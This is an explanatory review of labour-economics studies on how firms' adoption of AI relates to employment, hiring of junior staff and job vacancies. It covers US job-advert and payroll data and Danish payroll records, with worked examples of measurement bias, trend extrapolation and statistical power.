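A firm's adoption is measured as the share of its US employees who are AI workers. Across listed US companies, this share rose from 0.04 percent in 2007 to 0.29 percent in 2018, but at the median company it did not rise between 2010 and 2018.

Babina and colleagues compared changes in this share with changes in employment over the same eight years at 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. When a company's AI share rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its employment grew by 0.18 log points more, or about 20 percent, and its sales by 0.195 log points more. Sales per worker therefore hardly changed, as in the French data from 2017 to 2020, and in the accounting identity the employment growth corresponds to a rise in the volume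 of work. The companies that invested in AI also registered more trademarks and product patents. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped these companies develop new products, and found little sign that it saved labour.

Large companies account for the result. Among the smallest third of companies in each sector, the estimated effect on employment was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, while among the largest third it was 0.18 log points. In the 2025 euro area survey, the extra hiring was instead at small firms. Building AI in the 2010s took large amounts of data, which big companies had, whereas a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot without any data of its own.

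Fast-growing companies may have hired more AI staff because they were growing. Babina and colleagues found no difference in growth before companies invested in AI, and extra growth two to three years later. But this doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a new chief executive who expands the company and sets up an AI team, so the researchers needed an instrumental variable.

They used the universities where each company had recruited before the AI boom. People with AI training were scarce in the 2010s, and universities with strong AI research produced more of them, so companies that already recruited there could find AI staff more easily. For each company, the instrument is

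Σ over universities (share of the company's science and engineering staff in 2010 who graduated there) × (1 if the university is strong in AI research, 0 if not)

Babina and colleagues measured the share of each company's 2010 engineers who had studied at universities strong in AI, meaning those in the top 5 percent by number of AI researchers between 2005 and 2009. If 30 of a company's 100 engineers had studied at such universities, this instrument equals 0.30. They used it to predict how much each company's AI share would rise, and then related the predicted rise to employment growth. A chief executive appointed in 2014 can't change where the engineers of 2010 studied, so such appointments affect the estimate only if they were more common at companies that recruited more from these universities.

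With all controls included, the instrumented effect on employment was 0.33 log points, or about 39 percent, for each standard deviation of AI investment. This is larger than the simple estimate, but the difference is not statistically significant. Babina and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring AI staff may have shrunk the simple estimate, or that companies with poorer growth prospects invested more in AI.

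The method's weak point is its assumption that the universities affect employment only through AI. Engineers from these universities might also have been better at other technologies, such as cloud computing and mobile apps, which grew quickly in the 2010s. Babina and colleagues controlled for ties to universities strong in the rest of computer science and to the top ten universities overall. They also showed that companies with ties to AI-strong universities had not grown faster before 2010 or recruited more of their graduates in advance. These are good checks on the period before 2010, but the assumption also has to hold afterwards. Adding controls for the company's state reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.33 log points, so location explained a large part of the earlier figure. Differences between cities within a state may explain some of the rest.

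### Fewer vacancies where AI could do the work

With adverts from the same provider for the same years, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that AI went with less hiring. (This is a different study from the Census research on workplaces since 1978, though Acemoglu worked on both.) They measured exposure instead of adoption. They grouped each firm's adverts by local labour market and called each group an establishment. They then gave it a score:

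exposure = Σ over occupations (share of the establishment's 2010–12 adverts in that occupation) × (AI score of the occupation)

An establishment that advertised mainly for accountants scores higher than one that advertised mainly for roofers. The researchers related the score to the change in the number of vacancies between 2010–12 and 2016–18, leaving out vacancies for AI staff. They also left out the information and professional services sectors, because many firms there sell AI.

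Establishments with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, roughly the gap between finance and mining, posted about 16 percent more AI vacancies and about 14 percent fewer other vacancies. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI. Exposure was almost unrelated to other vacancies from 2010 to 2014, but had a strong negative relationship with them from 2014 to 2018, when AI vacancies took off.

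Acemoglu and colleagues used three sets of scores for occupations' exposure to AI, and the result depends on which set is used. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online workers how relevant recent progress in AI was to the abilities each occupation needs. Webb measured the overlap between AI patents and job descriptions. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used a 23-item questionnaire to judge which tasks machine learning could do. The table gives the approximate percentage change in non-AI vacancies for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

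| Source of the AI scores | No controls | Same firm, different places | Same, with share of sales and office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | −13.8 | −4.8 | −4.0 |
| Webb | −17.2 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | +7.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

Only the first row is negative throughout, and comparing establishments within the same firm cuts its estimate by about two-thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues give the last row the least weight because its scores also cover tasks that AI could not yet do, which is reasonable. But they also prefer the other scores because those predicted AI hiring better, and a reader who doesn't share that preference would find the evidence for lost vacancies much weaker.

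The fall in vacancies implies a smaller and less certain fall in jobs. Assuming that 40 percent of staff leave each year, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that employment in 2018 was 7.2 percent lower at establishments with one standard deviation more exposure to AI. The standard error was 4.7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 16 percent to a gain of about 2 percent. The researchers found no effect on total employment in exposed industries or occupations.

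Acemoglu and colleagues' own results explain much of why the same adverts show growth in one study and decline in the other. When they related hiring to the AI vacancies that establishments actually posted, as Babina and colleagues in effect did, the relationship was positive. They found a decline when they isolated the AI hiring that came from exposure, meaning having work that suited AI. Exposure explained only 1.6 percent of the differences in AI hiring between establishments. The rest had other causes, possibly including how fast an establishment expected to grow, and Babina and colleagues' measure includes AI hiring from all of these causes.

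For the small part of the rise in AI vacancies that exposure explains, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the fall in other vacancies, 4.81, by the rise in AI vacancies, 16.53, and get about 0.3. A 10 percent rise in AI vacancies due to the kind of work an establishment does would then go with 3 percent fewer other vacancies there. This calculation uses exposure as an instrument, so it assumes that establishments full of accountants and loan officers would otherwise have hired at the same pace as the rest. That is a strong assumption for the 2010s, when office work was changing for many reasons. Controlling for exposure to ordinary software left the main estimate almost unchanged, which rules out one of those reasons.

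### Separating lost tasks from firm growth

If AI removes tasks and also helps the firm grow, a study needs to measure both effects at the same firms. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tried to do this with profiles and adverts from Revelio Labs, which also supplied headcounts for the Ramp study. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they too mostly cover AI before chatbots.

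They first found the people who developed AI at each firm and used a language model to extract from their profiles the AI applications they had built. They then compared the description of each application with the tasks listed for every occupation in O*NET, a US database of job descriptions. If a bank's AI staff wrote that they had built a system to predict which borrowers would default, the tasks of the bank's credit analysts would count as exposed. Exposure in this study depends on the AI that the firm has adopted, so the same occupation can be exposed at one bank and not at another.

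To separate the effects, the researchers first compared two tasks performed by the same occupation at the same firm in the same year. When a task was one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the skills linked to it appeared 2 percent less often in the firm's later adverts, relative to other skills. This supports the idea that AI was replacing those tasks.

Next they compared occupations inside the same firm. They gave every firm its own effect for each year, which removes the firm's overall growth and leaves only shifts between its occupations. These shifts depended on the average AI exposure of an occupation's tasks and on how far that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. A customer service chatbot can do part of nearly every task an agent has, whereas software that files expense reports removes one chore and leaves the employee more time for the rest of the job. Over five years,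 a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of the firm's workforce by about 14.5 percent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent.

Finally, they replaced the firm-by-year effects with industry-by-year effects, so the estimate again included differences in growth between firms. Firms that used more AI grew faster, and employment in their exposed occupations also grew.

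Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, 100 of them analysts, and AI cuts the analysts' share from 10 percent to 8.55 percent. If the firm stays the same size, it needs about 86 analysts. If it grows by 17 percent, it still needs 100, so no analyst loses a job even though AI does part of their work. A researcher who compares occupations within the firm would find that the analysts' share fell, while one who compares firms would find that this firm grew.

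Hampole and colleagues combined the two and found small net effects. Within firms, employment in well-paid occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. After accounting for firm growth, these occupations gained slightly relative to the least exposed, because they are common at firms that adopt AI, and those firms grew faster. Business, financial and engineering occupations still saw their share of total employment fall by nearly 2 percent over five years. The share of some jobs that AI barely affects, such as food preparation, also fell, because restaurants seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

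To deal with selection, Hampole and colleagues adapted the university instrument, using growth in the number of AI graduates from each firm's usual universities. For individual occupations, they multiplied this growth by the occupation's average exposure at all other firms, so that a firm's choice to automate a job it was already struggling to fill would not affect the estimate. In their February 2025 draft, they used a different instrument, based on which other firms a company usually hired from, and found effects of about 14 and 8 percent, almost the same as the later ones. The similarity is reassuring, though both instruments assume that old recruiting networks affect a firm's growth only through AI.

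The growth half of the calculation needs the most caution, because some of it may be business stealing.

### Junior jobs after ChatGPT

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, applied the advert method to the chatbot period. Their May 2026 revision uses profiles and adverts from Revelio to follow about 281,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. A firm counts as an adopter once it has posted at least one advert for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. The researchers searched adverts for keywords and had a language model check whether each job fit this description. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had met this definition. They made up 3.7 percent of firms but had about 16 percent of the employment, so the average adopter was about five times as large as the average non-adopter.

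Revelio estimates the seniority of each job from its title and the worker's history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger treated the two lowest of Revelio's seven levels as junior and the rest as senior. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell at adopters relative to non-adopters, by about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

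They also measured the gap between junior and senior employment growth inside each firm, then compared that gap between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose an adopter's junior staff shrink by 5 percent while its senior staff grow by 8 percent, a gap of 13 points. At a non-adopter, juniors grow by 3 percent and seniors by 5 percent, a gap of 2 points. The estimate is the difference between the two gaps, an 11-point fall for juniors relative to seniors. A lost contract that shrinks junior and senior staff by the same proportion doesn't affect the estimate. This method also gave a fall of about 9 percent after six quarters.

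Junior employment at adopters declined mostly because they hired fewer juniors. Juniors also left less often, but hiring fell by more than departures did, which matches other evidence that firms shrink by leaving posts empty. Adopters promoted slightly more juniors, which accounts for little of the decline. The decline was larger in occupations more exposed to AI, and tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' adverts for junior staff.

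The timing of the decline is a problem for a causal interpretation. It began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but some adopters didn't post their first integrator advert until early 2025, and they can't have cut junior hiring in 2023 because of a system they had not begun to build. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over junior work and stopped recruiting in advance, but they say their data can't test this. If they are right and AI proves less capable than managers expected, some of the decline could reverse.

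A second analysis, which counts time from each firm's first integrator advert, avoids part of the problem. It showed no significant difference between adopters and other firms in the eight quarters before the advert, and a fall of about 8 percent in junior employment eight quarters after it. But the advert only roughly indicates when a firm began to use AI.

Another possibility is that the firms that went on to seek AI integrators were also those that cut graduate recruitment after the pandemic boom, when interest rates rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors only with juniors in the same industry, and the decline remained. They also tested whether junior employment at adopters usually reacts more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that it does. These checks make the interest-rate explanation less likely. They do less to rule out over-hiring during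 the boom, because two companies in the same industry could have over-hired graduates to very different degrees in 2021.

The Ramp study also took its headcounts from Revelio, but found that entry-level headcount rose by 12 percent at the firms that spent most on AI. Errors in Revelio's data are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. The Ramp firms averaged 27 workers, and many had venture capital, while integrator adverts identify large employers. A growing start-up needs more people at every level, whereas a large firm can cut its annual graduate intake without disrupting anything else. Both studies could be right about their own firms, but in both, the firms chose AI for reasons that may also have affected their hiring.

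A fall in junior jobs also may not show up in total hiring. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, examined the number of adverts US firms posted each month from September 2023 to November 2025. Their first measure of adoption was the share of firms in each of 72 industries that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services, or planned to. They tested whether industries with higher adoption posted fewer adverts one, three, six or twelve months later. They found no sign of a reduction, as seven of the eight estimates were positive and only one was statistically significant.

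Liu and Webber found no reduction in job adverts in industries that used more AI, but their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest one. For an industry with 10 percentage points more AI use, the six-month estimate is compatible with anything from about 4 percent fewer adverts to 3 percent more. They also measured adoption for individual firms, by the share of each firm's earlier adverts that asked for AI skills, and again found no reduction. They don't interpret either result as the effect of AI, and they point out that firms may have cut adverts for some occupations and added them for others.

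Some evidence of such cuts comes from Texas, where Dallas Fed economists found that firms have posted fewer openings in occupations with more automatable tasks since ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that AI exposure is still limited in both employment and vacancies, so these cuts could be hard to see in the total number of adverts.

### When hiring is also the measure of adoption

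Using job adverts to identify AI adopters biases the estimated effect on hiring upwards, because firms that post more adverts are more likely to be counted as adopters. Suppose that one advert in a hundred is for AI staff at every firm, and that AI has no effect on hiring. If a single AI advert is enough to count a firm as an adopter, a firm that posts 10 adverts has about a 10 percent chance of being counted, and a firm that posts 200 has an 87 percent chance. Adopters will then mostly be firms that recruit heavily, so AI adoption will be correlated with more hiring in a simple comparison.

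Liu and Webber's results for individual firms look like the product of temporary bursts of recruitment. A firm that had asked for AI skills posted more adverts one month later, with a coefficient of 0.082. The coefficient fell to 0.056 at three months, 0.028 at six and zero at twelve. If AI were making firms grow, the effect would more likely build up than disappear within a year. A burst of recruitment that includes a few AI posts and then ends would produce this decline. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, AI would have raised postings in 2025 by only 0.04 to 0.13 percent, because only 1.6 percent of adverts asked for AI skills.

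A burst of recruitment can also lower the estimate later. If a study uses the busy quarter as its baseline, the return to normal hiring looks like a reduction due to AI. This could affect studies of hiring after a firm's first AI advert, but it can't easily explain the fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. A firm that has just recruited heavily has more junior staff afterwards, but in their data junior employment at adopting firms fell below that at other firms.

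The AI recruits also add to employment, but at 90 percent of the listed companies that Babina and colleagues studied, the AI share of staff rose by 0.35 percentage points or less over eight years, so these workers explain almost none of a 20 percent difference in growth. Measuring AI workers as a share of staff instead of a number also weakens the link with company size, but doesn't remove it. For example, two companies might each start with 1,000 staff, none of them trained in AI, and lose half of them over eight years. Every new recruit has a 0.5 percent chance of being an AI worker. If the first company hires 500 people, it stays at 1,000 and has an AI share of 0.25 percent. If the second hires 1,500, it doubles in size and has an AI share of 0.375 percent. The faster-growing company has a higher AI share because more of its workforce is new.

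The university instrument avoids this, since it depends only on where a company's 2010 engineers had studied. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid it by measuring exposure before AI hiring took off and leaving AI vacancies out of the outcome. They ran into a related problem when testing whether vacancies fell most in the exposed occupations themselves. An establishment that happened to seek many accountants in 2010–12 would score as highly exposed and would then probably seek fewer, with or without AI, so they decided not to report that test.

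In the study of junior staff, the overlap could widen the gap between junior and senior employment. Firms probably fill most integrator posts with experienced people, whom Revelio counts as senior, so each hire raises senior employment at adopters and makes junior employment look weaker by comparison. At a firm with thousands of workers, a handful of integrators makes little difference.

### Firms and workers missing from the data

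Most of these measures miss firms that buy chatbot subscriptions without hiring a specialist. Counting these firms as non-adopters usually pushes the estimate towards zero, as it does in surveys that miss AI users. Hosseini and Lichtinger classify 3.7 percent of firms as adopters. If 18 percent used AI, as the Census survey found at the end of 2025, and the effect were the same at all of them, the study would measure about 85 percent of the true effect. If 60 percent used AI, it would measure about 42 percent.

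Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge this limitation, and found similar results when they also counted firms whose employees described doing integrator work. Babina and colleagues searched profiles for about a hundred AI products from outside suppliers, and adding these to their measure made little difference. Hampole and colleagues leave out outsourced AI. They cite survey evidence that 49 percent of intensive AI users do their own AI research and development, or 77 percent when weighted by employment.

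AI may also affect employment differently at firms that build it and firms that buy it, which would make the direction of the error unpredictable. If large firms that build their own systems cut junior staff while small subscribers add them, the integrator measure classes the builders as adopters and puts the subscribers in the comparison group. The estimate would then overstate the fall at builders and have the wrong sign for subscribers.

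Firms can also drop out of advert data by not advertising. Liu and Webber's main analysis uses the logarithm of a firm's monthly adverts, which is undefined when there are none. They have about 7.3 million observations for just over a million firms, or about seven of a possible 27 months per firm, so most months without adverts are probably missing. A firm that responds to AI by freezing recruitment would disappear from such a sample instead of showing a fall in adverts, which pushes the estimate upwards. Liu and Webber found similar results using the raw number of adverts, but that addresses the problem only if the sample for that analysis included months with no adverts.

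Online profiles and adverts also cover some workers badly. Cognism's profiles cover about 64 percent of the US workforce and slightly over-represent skilled employees. The Dallas Fed notes that Lightcast has too few adverts for farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. Whether these gaps make employment growth look too high or too low depends on which jobs change. Suppose a retailer has 60 office staff with online profiles and 40 warehouse staff without. AI replaces six office staff, and lower prices bring in enough orders for ten more warehouse jobs. Total employment rises by 4 percent, but the profiles show a fall of 10 percent. If AI replaced warehouse staff instead, the profiles would show no change. Babina and colleagues avoid the problem for their main outcome by taking total employment from company accounts.

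People also update their profiles late, which makes both recent hiring and recent job losses look smaller than they were. These delays bias a comparison between adopters and other firms only if they differ between the two groups or, in the study of juniors, if the difference in delays between junior and senior workers is not the same in both. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles in May 2025 and again in April 2026 to pick up late changes. They also checked the mix of workers against official statistics and found it stable over the period. Payroll records, which don't depend on what workers post online, also show falling employment among young people in exposed occupations, so late updates are unlikely to account for the whole decline.

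## Payroll records from Denmark and the United States

Payroll records avoid most of these gaps. In Denmark, the tax authorities collect them monthly for every job, and Statistics Denmark can link them to surveys of AI use. Two research teams have used these linked data and reached different conclusions. One found that employment at workplaces that encourage chatbots has changed by less than 2 percent relative to other workplaces. The other, in the study of firms that first used AI in 2023, found that employment at those firms fell well behind employment at firms without AI.

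### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers instead of firms. They invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations whose work chatbots can speed up, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, completed the survey in late 2024. Respondents reported whether they had used a chatbot for work and whether their employer encouraged it, and 43 percent said their employer did.

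The researchers then followed these people through the payroll records to December 2024. Chatbot users with an encouraging employer earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release and hardly changed afterwards. The monthly estimates rule out effects on earnings larger than 3 percent, and the yearly averages rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Results were similar for hours worked, for daily users, and for people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study, ruled out effects above 1 percent, which is a stronger claim than the current version makes.

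For employment, the comparison between workplaces matters more. Total hours in the surveyed occupations changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't, and the estimates again rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. They also rule out changes of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of staff aged 22 to 25, and of more than 0.5 percent of employment in monthly hires or separations.

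A survey of people with jobs misses anyone who is out of work because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the registers to follow everyone who worked at each workplace before ChatGPT, including those who left. These workers' hours didn't change either, which is good evidence against layoffs. But it doesn't show whether the workplaces hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

The sample could also miss some of the workplaces that shrank most, because it included only those with at least one person in a surveyed occupation in June 2024. Suppose 100 offices have two marketing staff each, and because of AI, ten of them cut one and another ten cut both. Marketing employment falls from 200 to 170, or 15 percent. In the 90 offices that the survey could still reach, it falls from 180 to 170, or less than 6 percent. This would hardly affect large workplaces, but it could hide job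 losses at small ones.

### Firms that first used AI in 2023

Bonin and colleagues started from firms' own answers to the official IT survey. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, the slides for a June presentation of the work, describe a sample of about 4,000 firms with roughly 800,000 workers. For each firm, they removed the usual seasonal pattern from employment, fitted a straight line to the years before 2023 and measured how far later employment strayed from that line:

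deviation = ln(employment) − seasonal pattern − the firm's own earlier trend

They then estimated

deviation = industry effect + size-group effect + month effect + β(month) × Adopter + error

Adopter equals one for firms that first used AI in 2023, and β measures how much further they deviated from their trend than similar firms without AI. In the September paper, the researchers fitted the trend to data from 2021 and 2022 and compared firms in the same detailed industry and month.

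After two years, employment at adopters was about 6 percent further below trend than at other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was about 11 percent. All of it came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, whose shortfall reached about 15 percent, while larger adopters stayed on trend. At adopters, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. The number of staff with less than two years at the firm fell by about 24 percent and separations did not rise, which is consistent with a hiring slowdown. The fall was sharpest among young, university-educated workers. Wages were unaffected.

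Larger adopters did change in one respect. They moved employment from exposed to less exposed occupations without changing their total.

### Why the Danish results differ

| | Encouraged workplaces | 2023 adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports AI use | Workers | Firms |
| Who counts as a user | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces without encouragement | Firms that reported no AI use |
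| Occupations | 11 highly exposed occupations | All |
| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Starting point | November 2022 | Each firm's trend in 2021–22 |
| Effect on employment | Less than 2 percent either way | −6 percent after two years, −11 percent by late 2025 |

The extra year of data explains only part of the conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end almost exactly two years after January 2023, and by then the 2023 adopters were already about 6 percent behind.

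The choice of occupations makes the conflict worse. Since Bonin and colleagues found the largest fall in exposed occupations, a study of 11 exposed occupations should have found a bigger effect than a study of whole firms. However, 28 percent of Humlum and Vestergaard's respondents worked in the public sector, including most of the teachers. School staffing depends on pupil numbers and public budgets, so it probably responds slowly to chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on employment among software developers or marketers either, but their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

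The way each study defines AI use probably matters more. Many employers restricted ChatGPT when it first came out, so some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 had probably done so for only a few months. Even at comparison workplaces where the employer offered no encouragement, enterprise chatbot or training, about 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used one by 36 percentage points. If the effect on employment is proportional to that share, and the effect of encouragement is at most 2 percent, then going from no workers having used a chatbot to all of them having done so could have an effect of up to 2/0.36 = 5.5 percent. That is close to the two-year shortfall at the 2023 adopters.

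The studies also measure different outcomes. Nobody's earnings fall when a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled, so the worker-level results could be zero even if hiring at adopters had slowed sharply. The limit on monthly hiring is also too loose to settle the matter. If a firm's monthly hiring fell by 0.25 percent of its staff, the firm would be 6 percent smaller after 24 months, but Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out only changes above 0.5 percent. Only their limit on total hours conflicts with the other study.

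Firm size may explain some of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard seem to have run the workplace comparison on individual survey responses, so a workplace with ten respondents counts ten times as much as one with a single respondent. Bonin and colleagues weighted their firms to represent the population, in which small firms are far more numerous. Large adopters stayed on trend in their data, so a study that gives large workplaces more weight should find a smaller fall. In the June version of their paper, however, the fall kept the same general pattern when they weighted firms by employment.

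The other big difference in the table is the baseline. Humlum and Vestergaard measured changes from November 2022, while Bonin and colleagues measured them against where each firm would have been if it had kept growing as it did in 2021 and 2022.

### Extrapolating a boom

Those years were unusual because firms in many countries hired heavily after the pandemic lockdowns. If the firms that later adopted AI were growing especially fast then, a return to normal growth would look like a fall caused by AI. In the invented example below, AI has no effect on anyone.

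| | Yearly growth, 2021–22 | Yearly growth, 2023–25 | Distance from trend after 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8% | 3% | −9% | −13% |
| Non-adopters | 3% | 2% | −2% | −3% |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −7% | −11% |

The three-year figure is (1.03/1.08)³ = 0.87 for adopters and (1.02/1.03)³ = 0.97 for non-adopters. These estimated effects are almost the same as those Bonin and colleagues found. But adopters in the example grew faster than non-adopters in every year. A researcher who measured growth from the end of 2022 would find that adopters gained 9 percent and non-adopters 6 percent, and would conclude that AI raised employment by about 3 percent. For the same firms, the estimated effect is +3 percent or −11 percent, depending on whether the researcher assumes the boom would have continued.

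If AI had no effect, adopters' growth would have to slow by about 4 percentage points a year more than non-adopters' growth in the same industry to produce the whole Danish result. That difference is large but plausible for small firms. Raymond and Dillon's eventual adopters, for instance, had a hiring surge in 2021 that soon faded.

Bonin and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the same method to non-adopters, so a slowdown that hit all firms equally cancels out. They also compared firms within detailed industries, which removes any boom and bust that a whole industry shared. Any difference between adopters and their direct competitors would remain.

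They also showed that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each firm's trend is a straight line fitted to its employment in 2021 and 2022. Whether the firm was booming or stagnant, deviations from that line have to average zero and can't slope up or down over the two years. The check can detect a bend within the period, such as a surge in 2021 that faded in 2022, but it can't show whether the growth rate was sustainable.

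Reweighting the comparison firms is a more useful test. In the June version, Bonin and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size, wage bill, hours and average wage before 2023. If adopters had fallen behind only because they were larger and paid better, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew from about 8 to about 14 percent. However, these characteristics do not include employment growth, and the own-trend problem arises from differences in growth. Matching each adopter with a non-adopter that grew equally fast in 2021 and 2022 would be a more direct test, although the matched non-adopters might be in a temporary boom, as with Rice and Guerrini's listed companies.

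The fall was concentrated in exposed occupations, which also favours an AI effect, since a general slowdown would be expected to hit a firm's warehouse as well as its marketing department. This isn't conclusive, because the boom may also have been concentrated in exposed jobs. If an adopter's office and software staff grew by 15 percent a year in 2021–22 and by 5 percent a year afterwards, they would be 24 percent below trend three years later. The fall occurred at small firms and not at large ones, which is also ambiguous, because small firms may have reorganised more quickly around AI or may have grown more erratically during the boom.

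Bonin and colleagues also ranked the smaller firms by their growth relative to trend. The fastest-growing adopters did as well as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap appeared at the median and below, so a few collapsing firms can't explain the result. But because the ranking is relative to trend, firms that boomed and then slowed would also fall in the lower half.

The estimate for late 2025 fits an extrapolation error slightly less well. An error in a firm's trend adds the same amount to the gap every year, so a gap of 6 percent after two years should be about 9 percent after three, but the estimate was 11 percent. The two-point difference is small enough to be noise, and Bonin and colleagues describe the widening as roughly linear.

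They make no causal claim, but the central bank's public statements went a little further. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Danmarks Nationalbank, said that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". Krogstrup also said that the long-term effect was highly uncertain and that people who might have joined these firms seemed to have found jobs elsewhere.

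Humlum and Vestergaard's yearly averages also have a problem with trends, but theirs pushes the estimate towards zero. Their regression gives adopters a separate straight-line trend fitted to the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT's release. If AI reduces employment gradually, the regression will treat part of the decline as an existing trend. For example, suppose the gap between adopters and other workplaces is zero until November 2022 and then widens steadily to 6 percent by December 2024. The average gap during 2024 is 4.7 percent, but this regression would estimate it at 2.9 percent. The researchers acknowledge the effect in their results on workers changing occupation, where the yearly averages are smaller than the month-by-month estimates. The monthly estimates for workplaces leave out the trend and also show no gap, so the trend can't explain the null result on employment,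 but the yearly averages alone are weaker evidence for that result.

### How large a fall the data could detect

Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same firms with annual balance-sheet data, which most studies of adoption use. The confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 percent, so a researcher with only those data would have reported no significant effect. The 11 percent fall lies outside the bands, but the accounts available to the researchers in June ended in 2024, when the gap in the monthly records was about 6 percent, which is inside them.

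A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant effect when there really is one. If the bands are ordinary 95 percent intervals, their width implies a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points (13 divided by 2 × 1.96). That gives the following power at the usual 5 percent significance level:

| True effect on employment | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|
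| −3% | 15% |
| −6% | 44% |
| −10% | 85% |

Such a study would therefore miss a real fall of 6 percent more often than not. If ten teams studied ten such samples, about six would report no effect and four a significant fall. A reader counting the results would think the studies disagreed, even though the real effect was the same in all ten.

Monthly payroll records are more precise partly because they allow a better estimate of each firm's trend. Annual figures for 2021 and 2022 provide only two points, and a line through two points fits perfectly, so an odd figure in either year distorts the forecast. Monthly records provide 24 points, but they add less information than that number suggests because a firm's headcount in March is nearly the same as in February. More data also won't correct the bias if the 2021–22 trend is the wrong benchmark.

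"No significant effect" can therefore mean very different things. Humlum and Vestergaard's 2 percent limit rules out any large average effect of encouraging chatbot use up to the end of 2024. A study with an interval from −8 to +5 percent rules out almost none of the estimates in the literature. When a source reports only that employment at firms using AI "did not differ significantly" from that at other firms, as the Banque de France's post does, readers need the interval to know which of these results it resembles.

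### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for more than 26 million workers at US firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and the sample included 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. The records don't show whether a firm uses AI, so the researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work large language models could do and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment across these groups for workers of different ages.

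Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

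About half of the 19 percent shortfall comes from growth in the comparison group. If young people's employment in less exposed jobs had stayed flat, the shortfall would have been 11 percent. A hiring boom in, say, care work would widen the shortfall even if young programmers' employment didn't change.

The sample also affects the result. It includes only firms that survived the whole period, has few firms with fewer than 10 employees, and contains more exposed occupations than the US economy does. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. One possible reason is that the job market worsened for graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI does the kind of work graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes part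 of the effect.

### Interest rates and timing

The main dispute is whether the decline began too early for AI to have caused it, and whether higher interest rates explain it instead. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, when hiring was already slowing at many technology and finance companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and few firms could have reorganised work around it within months. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the link between AI and falling early-career employment as debated, and one paper they cite is titled *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves report that exposed and less exposed occupations were diverging before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic.

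They reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rate increases, and when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. These results are strong evidence against the 2022 shock to technology companies as the only explanation. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that borrowing still costs more than it did in 2021, because high rates can discourage expansion even after they stop rising.

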